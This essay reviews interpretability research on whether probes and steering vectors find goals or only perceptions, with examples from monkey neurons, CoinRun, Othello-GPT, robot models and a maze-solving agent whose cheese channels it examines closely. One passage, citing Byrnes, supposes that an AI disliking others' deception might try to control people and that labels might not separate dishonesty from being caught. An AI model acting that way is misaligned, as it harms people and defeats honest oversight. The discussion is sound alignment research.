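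Newsome and colleagues disputed this result, according to the review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*. They objected that the experiment had not reproduced the activity that earlier studies found during the delay before a choice, so Leathers and Olson might have recorded from a different population of neurons. Leathers and Olson replied that their main finding still held, because the neurons fired more for larger penalties early in the trial, while the monkey was deciding.

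The same task gave different results in other brain areas. In an earlier experiment that Leathers describes, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as expected of neurons that encode value. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, fired more for both. Even the activity of some muscles correlates with the value of an action, although muscles don't determine what an animal wants.

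Leathers also tested 50 neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. They fired 47% more for larger rewards and showed no overall change for larger penalties. He concludes they encode value, partly because neurons that responded more to larger rewards tended to respond less to larger penalties. This correlation was only just significant in the combined data (p = 0.042) and not significant in either monkey alone. The amygdala neurons clearly differed from those in LIP, but they may have mainly encoded rewards rather than good and bad on a single scale.

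A forecast of success can pass both the devaluation test and a test that only moves the cheese. The seeker in the toy network reaches the cheese with probability 0.88 whichever side the cheese is on, so an accurate forecast stays at 0.88 when the cheese moves. If feeding the mouse lowers h to 0, the forecast falls to 0.5, because the mouse then reaches the cheese only half the time. To tell the forecast from h, the investigator has to vary how hard the task is. Adding a door that stops the mouse on half of its runs lowers the forecast from 0.88 to 0.44 but leaves h at 1.

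Some neurons seem to encode this sort of forecast. In *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes*, Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza (2025) showed two monkeys separate cues for the probability and size of a coming reward. Some amygdala neurons responded to the probability but not the size, whereas a neuron that encoded the prospect's value would have responded to both. A signal that tracks progress toward a goal can also be mistaken for a representation of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite an experiment in which neurons in mice tracked how far the animal had got through a task, and suggest that the mice could reach a goal without representing it explicitly. Such a signal could be the same at the halfway point of every maze, but it would change during each run even if the mouse wanted the cheese just as much throughout.

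### Comparing the signal with a description

Another safeguard is to compare the probe with a baseline that uses only descriptions of the objects. Suppose a probe reads a score for each food from a mouse's network, and the scores correctly predict 90% of the mouse's choices between two foods. The investigator then trains a separate model to predict the choices from written descriptions of the foods alone. If this model is also right 90% of the time, the probe's scores may reflect only that cheese is fatty and cork is inedible, which a mouse could register without wanting either. Work on preference vectors in language models, discussed later, uses such a baseline.

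The comparison needs agents that want different things. If every mouse in the sample loves cheese, a description of the scene predicts every choice, and a motivational signal can't improve the prediction even if it exists. If half the mice avoid cheese, the same description predicts which way a mouse will run only half the time. A signal that does better must contain information about the mouse as well as the cheese, though that information could again be about the mouse's next step rather than its goal.

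Leathers and Olson's experiment included a similar check on the pictures. The pictures that signalled a large penalty to one monkey signalled a small reward to the other, so any response to their colours or shapes should have been the same in both. But the LIP neurons in each monkey fired more for the pictures that signalled the large penalty to that monkey. In one monkey this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out trials that repeated a failed one, but the contrast between the two monkeys remained. The pictures' appearance is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The neurons could still have reflected what each monkey had learned about the pictures, because that differed between the monkeys along with the outcomes.

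### Changing one without the other

A double dissociation requires two interventions, one that changes only perception and one that changes only motivation. The investigator also needs separate measures of perception and motivation. In the toy maze, she could train the mouse to press a button on the side where it sees cheese, whichever way it then runs. Suppose the cheese is on the left. Setting c to −1 should make a seeker press the right-hand button and run right. Setting h to −1 should also make it run right, but it should still press the left-hand button.

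This test compares an edit to perception with an edit to motivation. Both edits change the mouse's behaviour by making it run right. After the perception edit, the mouse is still running to the cheese's recorded position, so its goal is the same. After the motivation edit, it is running away from that position. To measure motivation, the investigator therefore has to score each run against the cheese's recorded position, not its real one.

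Both interventions are needed because some abilities are easier to disrupt than others. If an edit to h changed where the mouse ran but not which button it pressed, pressing the button might simply be the easier task, and a stronger edit of any kind might disrupt both. This explanation becomes much less likely if another edit disrupts the button presses while the mouse keeps running toward where it perceives the cheese to be.

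Leathers describes two findings in monkeys that come close to a double dissociation. When researchers switched off LIP on one side of the brain, the monkeys responded less often and more slowly to things on the opposite side of space. The size of the reward there did not change this effect, and the monkeys could still choose by value. Monkeys with amygdala damage have generally normal vision, but the sight of food affects their heart and circulation less, and they are less afraid of a fake snake. They can also still choose by value, so the damage does not remove all motivation. The two findings come from different experiments with different measures.

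Recordings alone can show only that different neurons carry different signals. In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation* (2013), Bissonette, Burton and colleagues varied the size of the reward that rats could earn and the punishment they risked for an error. A larger reward makes a trial both more valuable and more motivating, while the threat of punishment makes it less valuable but more motivating. They found separate groups of neurons for value and for motivation. By "motivation" they mean roughly how driven the rat is, which is narrower than a representation of what it pursues. A double dissociation would also require disrupting each group in turn and finding that only the matching behaviour changed.

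A failed double dissociation in an artificial network is hard to interpret. If every edit to a layer changes both the button presses and the goal, the layer may represent the two only in combination, or the investigator may have chosen poor steering vectors. A vector meant to change h but containing a little of c will alter both, even if the layer represents h and c completely separately.

### Reading a goal from a network's weights

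Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network usually contains a distinct goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. In both tasks the network had to sort points into two groups, but the groups came from different distributions. They then trained a linear and a non-linear classifier to tell from a network's weights alone which task it had learned, and neither did better than chance.

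They conclude that a goal can be realised in many ways, so most pairs of goals are impossible to tell apart in the weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 does exactly the same as one that multiplies it by −6 and then by −1, although their weights have nothing obvious in common.

In this example, though, anyone who multiplies the weights together gets 6 both times. A network's weights determine everything it does, so unless one solution happened to fit both of Rajcic and Søgaard's tasks, the weights must have contained the answer. Running each network on some sample points would probably have revealed which task it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the kind of classifier they used may have caused the failure, but they think the deeper reason is the lack of a unique goal representation.

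The result applies only partly to agents' activations. These networks sorted points and did not act in an environment, so their "goals" were just the tasks they were trained on, with no separate record of something to seek or avoid. Investigators also usually train a probe on a single agent, where the weights are fixed and a given unit does the same job each time, so they don't need every cheese-seeking network to represent its goal in the same way.

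But if her agent has only ever sought cheese, she has no examples of it pursuing anything else, which she needs to train a goal probe. She could borrow examples from agents with other goals, but networks can represent goals differently, so a direction that goes with seeking in one may mean something different in another. An agent that can switch goals on command would give her examples of cheese-seeking and of other pursuits with the same weights. She would then have to check that her probe detected the goal and not the command.

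## What do methods for mapping perception find inside agents?

An agent's perceptions are much easier to find than its goal, because an investigator can show it thousands of different scenes. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) used such scenes to map what an agent sees in CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level.

The agent had no memory. At each step, its network received one 64-by-64-pixel picture and produced a score for each of nine actions, and these scores set the policy. Another output, called the value head, estimated the value. The only reward was a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level, multiplied by 0.999 for each step still to go. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the correct value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

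### From pictures to named objects

The map covers the third of five layers that scan the picture patch by patch. This layer has 32 channels, which give 32 activations at each position in the picture. Hilton and colleagues ran a few thousand pictures from the agent's play through the network. They then reduced the 32 channels to a handful of directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that rebuilds a large table of numbers from a few recurring patterns. They named each direction by looking at the patches where it was strongest. One direction corresponded to buzzsaws, another to coins, and another to enemies moving left.

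The names are approximate. For example, the coin direction also responds to a white square in the top left corner, which the game displays when the agent is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the picture, so the network can use one direction for both.

The factorisation worked better on attributions than on the activations themselves. An attribution measures how much an activation contributed to one of the network's outputs, here the value:

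attribution = activation × average sensitivity of the value to that activation

The method averages the sensitivity as all the layer's activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. Suppose a coin feature has an activation of 2, and raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the value, but raising it further adds nothing. A method that measured sensitivity only at 2 would assign the coin feature no contribution. The average sensitivity between 0 and 2 is 0.05, and multiplying that by the activation of 2 gives the correct contribution of 0.1.

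Hilton and colleagues call a positive attribution "good news" and a negative one "bad news". Coins are usually good news, and buzzsaws and enemies are usually bad news. The same calculation works for any output, so an investigator can also find which objects raise the score for jumping.

### Why good news is not yet a goal

The activation in the formula only records that there is a buzzsaw at a certain place. The sign comes from the sensitivity, which depends on the weights in later layers, so the map is not a list of what the agent likes and dislikes. If the cheese-avoiding mouse had a value head, its cheese feature could be identical to the cheese-seeking mouse's, but cheese would lower its value estimate.

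The sign adds information that a detector alone lacks, but that information is part of a forecast of how the agent will do. A spectator who had bet on the agent would also expect a worse result on seeing a buzzsaw.

The sign can mislead even as a forecast. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues imagine a case where the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In the second case the wall would have a negative sign, although it doesn't lower the agent's chances. A positive sign on the coin may likewise indicate only that the end is near. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which also trained with the coin at the end of each level, generally ignored coins that they put elsewhere.

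The map was good at explaining mistakes. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% when the agent's own crouching figure activated the buzzsaw feature. Both mistakes were about the scene, and neither lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

### Blinding the agent to one kind of object

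To test the map, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. If a is the list of activations at one position and v is the feature's direction, the edit has the same effect as replacing a with

a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

For example, if v = (1, 0), the activations (3, 2) become (0, 2). Each of the real directions lay almost entirely along a single channel, so each edit nearly disconnected one channel. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

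| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly affected the intended object. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can turn round. The first edit left the agent with some ability to avoid buzzsaws (last row), so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit never removed more than about half of this ability without harming the agent's other abilities.

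The failure rates show that the features affect behaviour, but not whether the edited agent fails to see buzzsaws or sees them and no longer tries to avoid them. Blindness is more likely, because the feature is in an early layer and responds to how a buzzsaw looks. An investigator could check by training a probe to detect buzzsaws from a later layer of the edited network. If the probe could no longer detect the buzzsaws that the agent hits, the edit would have removed them from the agent's representation of the scene.

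Hilton and colleagues found far more interpretable features in CoinRun agents that had trained on many different levels. For agents trained on 100 levels, two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable, and the agents finished about 63% of unseen levels. With 100,000 training levels, the figures were 84% and 99%. These results led to the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to form interpretable features for whatever varies enough in its training. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and the researchers who scored the features could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, which may have biased their scores. If the hypothesis is right, it makes goals harder to find, because CoinRun varied the layout of walls, enemies and buzzsaws from level to level but always rewarded the same thing.

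### A board drawn from the player's side

The Othello experiment mentioned earlier went further, because its network never saw the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, each written as the name of a square. Its only task was to continue the list with a legal move. A legal move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well (0.02%) when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it can't just have memorised games.

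A non-linear probe reconstructed the board from the activations in one late layer with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of a network with random weights. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, never had an error rate below 20%. Li and colleagues made the edits described earlier by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to a different colour.

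The linear probes failed because they had the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. The best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. To see why, let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

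colour = m × t

If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe can read either one but can't multiply them to get the colour. The investigator of the toy mouse had a similar problem with the product ch.

Labeling squares "mine" or "yours" also made it simpler to edit the network's representation of the board. When Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations, the network made an average of 0.10 errors in listing the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

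Later work has mostly confirmed that the network represents the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the "mine" and "yours" labels could be read even from a network with a single layer, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reported further evidence from larger language models such as LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. That account is probably too simple for the second half of a game, because Nanda and colleagues found that the network often identified the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. It may have used a shortcut, since any given empty square is more likely to be a legal move later in the game.

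In Othello-GPT's map of the board, "mine" means only that a disc has the colour of the player about to move. Applying the rules requires this information, so even a player trying to finish with as few discs as possible would need the same map. The label therefore doesn't show a preference for those discs. Othello-GPT learned only to make legal moves, unlike AlphaZero, a program that learned to win and also estimates its chances of winning.

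### Do a robot's features describe the scene or command the motion?

Researchers now apply the same methods to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In these models, a feature's name can fit the scene, the instruction and the movement equally well.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a network's weights to find features called "fast", "slow" and "up". When a unit in certain layers is active, it adds a fixed vector that favours particular words to the network's running state. They grouped units that favour related words and held them at a constant activation while the model ran. In a simulator, the "fast" units produced arm movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" units did.

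The results on a real robot were less consistent. When the robot carried a toy penguin to a basket, the "low" units gave the lowest paths, but the "high" units made little difference. In a second task, with a toy seal, the robot followed the unsteered model while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have commanded. The "slow" units gave the slowest commanded movements, and the "fast" units again had little effect.

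A "fast" unit might register that something in the scene is moving quickly, represent a request to hurry, or simply enlarge the next movement. The unit's favoured words don't distinguish these roles, since "fast" fits all three. Steering overrides a unit's activation, so the steering experiments show what the unit can cause but not what normally activates it. An investigator would also have to record the units while a quick object passes a still robot, and again while the robot moves quickly through a still scene.

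There is some evidence that the "up" units act as commands. Steering those in late layers, close to the output, raised the arm almost as much on average as steering them in all layers, while steering those in early layers hardly raised it. But a late layer could also represent a target height. As with the thermostat, one could test this by steering the units when the arm is already at the target height. The arm should stay there if the units set a target, but keep rising if they command upward movement. Either way, the robot would still be taking the penguin to the basket, so the edit would change how it carries out its task more than it would change the goal.

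Häon and colleagues warn that a group of "slow" units may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that an "up" vector can behave differently in another context. A word list is therefore weak evidence that a unit or vector represents a particular movement, and even weaker evidence that it represents a goal.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared how well linear probes can read states and actions in four of these models. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the position of the robot's hand. Scores for upcoming movements were much lower, and lower still on data from real robots.

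This gap does not show that the models represent the scene better than their own actions. Some of the models receive measurements of the robot's position as an input, which makes that position easy to read back. The probes also read the network before it generated any action and, in two of the models, left out the separate module that produces the movements. Recorded movements of real robots are also noisier.

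Buurmeijer and colleagues got closer to motivation by training a probe to predict the robot's choices. The robot had to take either a banana or a metal fork to a blender, and it took the banana in 52% of runs. They trained the probe on these runs, then edited the activations just enough to make the probe predict the banana. With the edit, the robot took the banana in all 50 runs. When they changed the written instruction instead, it took the banana in 40% of runs.

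Both objects were present each time, so a probe that only detected bananas could not have predicted the choice. The probe may still have detected where the arm was heading, or which object the model matched to the instruction. Swapping the banana and the fork would test the first possibility. If the edit only steers the arm toward one side, the robot should pick up the fork after the swap.

Accurately decoding what a robot perceives may also help little in predicting what it will do. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes recovered grounding, the match between words and things in the scene, with over 99% accuracy. It concludes that the fault it investigated lay in the later pathway that produces actions.

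### The first-person problem

To find buzzsaws or discs, an investigator shows a network many different inputs and looks for activations that change with them. This works well for perception, but a goal that stays the same across inputs causes no such change for her to detect. In the toy mouse, she would find c easily but could miss h, which never changes in a seeker. A sparse autoencoder trained on the seeker would probably absorb h into b, the constant it adds to every reconstruction.

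Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, calls a version of this the first-person problem in a comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. That essay proposes aligning an AI by finding its internal search process and pointing that process at a concept people have chosen. Byrnes supports the general idea, but he expects an AI's own intentions to be especially hard to find, because researchers can't identify them just by showing the AI something and seeing which neurons activate.

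Byrnes gives the example of a video in which Alice deceives Bob. Researchers could label many such videos and find a feature that responds to deception, but the AI would be watching someone else deceive. Disliking other people's deception is also different from not wanting to deceive. Byrnes thinks an AI that only dislikes deception by others could be dangerous, presumably because it might try to control people to stop them lying. The alternative is to let the AI act and label what it does. Byrnes calls this scary because the actions might do harm and the labels might not separate being dishonest from getting caught.

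A first-person representation may be easier to find when the agent's role changes, as it does in Othello-GPT. The network predicts moves for Black and White in turn, so a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, and a probe can show whether the network represents a disc's color or its owner. If the network had only predicted Black's moves, every black disc would have been "mine", and even a probe that read the board perfectly could not have distinguished the two representations.

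## Did the maze-solving network's cheese channels encode a goal or a location?

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer, Alex Turner and colleagues reported that they had found a goal inside a trained agent and could often redirect the agent by changing a single number. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes their experiments on a simulated mouse that runs through mazes to a piece of cheese. As far as they knew, nobody had pinpointed a goal representation in a trained policy network before. But most of their results would look the same if they had instead found the network's record of where the cheese is.

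### A mouse that found its cheese in one corner

Mini and colleagues used maze-solving networks that Langosco and colleagues had already trained for their work on goal misgeneralization. Each of the 15 networks had 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each was trained in 100,000 randomly generated mazes and earned 10 points for reaching the cheese. The networks differed only in where the cheese could be during training. For the first it was always in the top right square, for the second it was anywhere in the top right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with cheese in the top right 5×5 squares.

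Like the CoinRun agents, the network has no memory and takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture as input, but here the picture shows the whole maze. The mouse always starts in the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares.

When the cheese was outside its usual region, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes ran on toward the top right corner, and sometimes did neither, stopping well short of the corner. To find out what made the difference, the team collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square, the fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting that it would get the cheese is 71.4% accurate. A logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, was 82.4% accurate. It used the straight-line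 distance from the cheese to the top right corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line.

The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered the regression's accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

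Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. This fits shard theory, which Turner favours and which holds that training gives an agent a collection of goals that different situations activate. He also points out that running to the corner could not have been enough in training. The cheese could be on any of 25 squares in that corner, so the network also needed a way to guide the mouse the last few steps.

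They also describe the mouse's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated", because a mouse that cared only about the number of steps to the cheese would ignore the straight-line distance. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Across 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks, the number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner always had the expected effect, but the straight-line distance from the decision square had the expected effect in only nine.

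The statistics don't show why cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more. The mouse may want that cheese more, or it may be worse at recognising cheese elsewhere because it never had to in training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) found that when the cheese was placed as in training, a total activation above 30 in channel 121 of a maze-solving network meant that the cheese was almost certainly up from the mouse. The same reading was less reliable in other mazes. If later layers rely on this signal, some of the mouse's wrong turns could be mistakes about where the cheese is.

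### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly covers the picture. Turner and Grietzer looked through the channels while moving the cheese around the maze, and found 11 whose activations moved with it. In channel 55, the activations were usually about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero, the mouse sought the cheese slightly but reliably less, and he saw no other change in its behaviour.

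As with the toy mouse, a search like this could easily miss a signal like h, which stays the same wherever the cheese goes.

The team then tested whether the 11 channels carry the cheese's location and little else. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze with different walls. If so, the mouse should have behaved much as before when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise as though its own cheese had moved to where it was in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place.

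The figure of 11% should have been zero if the channels carried nothing except the cheese's location. A second comparison is less flattering to the hypothesis. It gives the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Activations replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

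Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese channels, which supports the hypothesis. But more than two thirds of these channels' effect occurred even when the cheese had not moved. Mini and colleagues suggest they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse's actions. They add that an average can't distinguish many trivial changes from a few important ones.

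Even a perfect result would have provided little evidence about goals, because both sets of activations came from the same network. If one of the channels had held a fixed value for how strongly the network pursued the cheese, the swap would have replaced it with the same value.

This mouse complicates the argument because how strongly it pursues cheese depends on where the cheese is. A channel that encoded how strongly a particular piece of cheese attracts the mouse would also change in a swap. When the team swapped in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right instead. The new activations may have encoded only a weak attraction, or they may have encoded the new location accurately while later layers respond less to cheese so far from the top-right corner.

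### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

In their best-known experiment, the team changed one activation out of 32,768. They set a single point in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and the mouse often ran to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had chosen +5.5 by trying different values on one maze. The rest of the channel seems to matter little, because replacing all its other activations with −0.2 gave almost the same result, though the mouse was slightly less drawn to the real cheese.

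To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated

normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct action at each of the n steps on the direct route. If a route has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the result is about 0.71. The root makes long and short routes comparable.

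In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average probability over all squares of 0.647 per step that the mouse would follow the route. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695. Because the probabilities multiply, this increase would double the mouse's chance of following a ten-step route without a pause or wrong turn, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

The edits made squares easier to reach at every distance from the mouse's usual route to the top right corner, but the squares farthest from that route were still the hardest to reach. In the discussion of the online version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a team member roughly guessed that in the largest mazes, editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

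Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits for tracking cheese, which they hadn't found.

These edits had much the same effect as moving the cheese, only weaker, and moving the cheese does not change what the mouse wants. A simple explanation is that the team changed the mouse's record of where the cheese is, as the investigator did to the cheese-seeking program, and that the mouse is still pursuing cheese. The team call the edits retargeting, though that term normally means changing what an agent pursues without retraining it.

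### Hiding the cheese

Turner had also tried a cruder method, which was to subtract the cheese from the network's activations. He ran the network on two pictures of a maze that were identical except for the cheese, with the mouse at the start in both, and took the difference:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

The team could then add any multiple α of this vector while the mouse ran through the maze:

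edited activations = normal activations + α × cheese vector

Suppose a layer has two activations and, with the mouse at the start, they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). Subtracting it (α = −1) at the start turns (1, 3) into (0, 2), so the rest of the network receives the same input as it would in a maze with no cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change but the vector does not, so an exact match is no longer guaranteed.

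Subtracting the cheese vector worked well throughout the maze. Over 100 mazes, it reduced the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. To check that the subtraction wasn't simply damaging the network, the team added random numbers of a similar size instead, and the mouse's moves became incoherent. Adding the cheese vector (α = +1), however, did almost nothing.

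A vector from one maze usually had no effect in another, which counts against the team's initial idea that the vector might represent a general motivation to get cheese. If it did, it should have worked across mazes, and adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly.

Grietzer proposed that the vector changes the mouse's ability to see cheese at one spot. Subtracting it would hide the cheese there, while adding it would mark the spot more strongly as cheese, which might make no difference to a mouse that can already see the cheese. If he was right, the vector should also work in other mazes with cheese in the same place. It did, even when the walls were different, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

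Another prediction is that subtracting the vector would make the mouse behave as it does in a maze without cheese. In some mazes its behavior was identical, but in a few it differed. According to an appendix heading in the study, subtracting the vector "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location". This seems at odds with the main text, which presents the vector as a way to weaken the mouse's pursuit of cheese.

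The way the vector is built also favours Grietzer's hypothesis, because the subtraction cancels anything that is the same in both pictures, including a fixed desire for cheese. In the toy network, c is 1 when there is cheese on the left and 0 when there is none, and h is 1 because the mouse seeks cheese. Subtracting (c, h) = (0, 1) from (1, 1) gives (1, 0), which removes h. The mouse's desire would remain in the vector only if the layer combined it with the cheese's position, as the product ch does, or if seeing cheese made the mouse want it more.

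His explanation of why adding the vector does nothing is less secure. The mouse missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square, so a stronger signal could have improved its results. In the channel 55 experiments, the team used values far above 0.6 because they worked better, which suggests that exaggerating the signal can help. Adding the cheese vector at full strength would only roughly double the normal signal, but the team tried other strengths and found no appreciable improvement. It is unclear why exaggerating the cheese signal attracts the mouse in one experiment but not in the other.

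### Sending the mouse to the corner

In a follow-up, Turner looked for a second vector that would change the mouse's behaviour. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more likely to head for the top right when it could get closer to the very corner of the picture. Turner therefore edited a maze to open a path to the corner and calculated

top-right vector = activations with the open path − activations without it

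When Turner added this vector in mazes where the path was closed, the mouse often went to the top right corner, including in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. The effect was small at half strength, and at 20 times full strength the mouse no longer behaved coherently. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

The two vectors have opposite asymmetries:

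| What the vector represents | Already in the maze? | Effect of adding the vector | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Yes | Almost none | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Open path to the corner | No | Mouse often goes to the corner | Almost none |

Both asymmetries make sense if the vectors change what the network registers in the scene. Hiding cheese has an effect only if the maze contains cheese, and adding an open path has an effect only if that path isn't already open. The study suggests instead that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority. But then subtracting the vector should lower the priority and make the mouse go to the corner less often.

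The top-right vector works in a wider range of mazes than the cheese vector, but it more likely encodes a place in the picture than a general desire to be in the top right. A vector from one large maze sent the mouse to the top right corner of another with different walls, which is consistent with either explanation. A small maze, however, appears in the middle of the picture the network receives, surrounded by solid wall, so its top right corner is close to the middle of the picture. When Turner added the vector from a 3-by-3 maze in a much larger one, the mouse ran competently to the middle of the larger maze, whereas a desire to be in the top right would have sent it to the corner.

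A marked place could still be a destination rather than the location of something the mouse perceives, just as a temperature stored in a thermostat could be its target or its reading. Turner's result is evidence against a general preference for corners, but it doesn't show whether the network detects an open path at that place or has the place as its target.

Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two edits hardly interfered. He saw this as a way to choose and combine the network's goals. But hiding one object in the picture and adding another would have the same effect.

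### Motivation or belief?

Readers of the online version raised this problem soon after it appeared. One of them, CatGoddess, asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. CatGoddess thought a belief was at least as likely, because moving the cheese should change where the mouse thinks the cheese is.

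Grietzer replied that the channels all record the cheese's location but seem to start different computations, which make the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He described each channel as "a perceptual gate" to one of these computations. The team had some evidence for this, since editing a point in channel 88 redirected the mouse in much the same way as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 seemed to work only in certain parts of the maze.

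If Grietzer is right, information about the cheese enters through the channels, and whatever makes the mouse pursue the cheese comes later in the network. He therefore concedes most of what CatGoddess suggested about channel 55 itself. The team had not yet worked out how the later layers use any of the channels.

Turner defended the word "motivation" more directly, counting a change in where the agent thinks the cheese is as one way of changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he means, roughly, the part of the network that attracts the mouse to a place in the maze that depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. He added that motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not motivational in themselves. He predicted that people would find this strange the first few times they saw it, and might look at a channel that only encodes the cheese's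 position and wonder where the motivation really is.

Turner is right that motivation has to be made of simpler parts. Even h in the toy network is only a number. But his definition does not separate h from c, the position of the cheese. It probably also includes too much, because the first layers, which detect the cheese's colours and edges, also help attract the mouse to a location that moves with the cheese.

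CatGoddess accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts but raised a practical objection. Editing beliefs can redirect a simple agent, but it would not give "scalable control" over a more capable one that makes complicated plans. An engineer could not reliably work out which false beliefs would make such an agent follow an instruction like "put the red balls in the blue basket". Some other part of the agent might allow this kind of control, and CatGoddess would call that part its values.

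Turner agreed that edits to beliefs would not scale. He said he was more interested in how training builds motivational circuits, and in new methods for steering AI. Understanding those circuits still requires knowing what each part does, so the distinction between encoding a goal and encoding a location matters for his purpose too.

Another reader proposed subtracting the cheese at successive layers to find where perception ends and planning begins. At the input, the subtraction erases the cheese from the picture. If it also works in a later layer, that layer is probably still decoding the picture, and planning begins at the layer where the subtraction stops working. This test would be easy to run, but it might put the boundary too early. The team computed the cheese vector with the mouse at the start, so in a layer that combines the positions of the mouse and the cheese, the vector could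 stop working as soon as the mouse moved, even if the layer did no planning.

Before publishing their results, the team invited predictions about the network. One respondent gave about a 12% chance that researchers could edit what the mouse was trying to do without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. The estimate applied only to "something more nontrivial than editing where it perceives the cheese".

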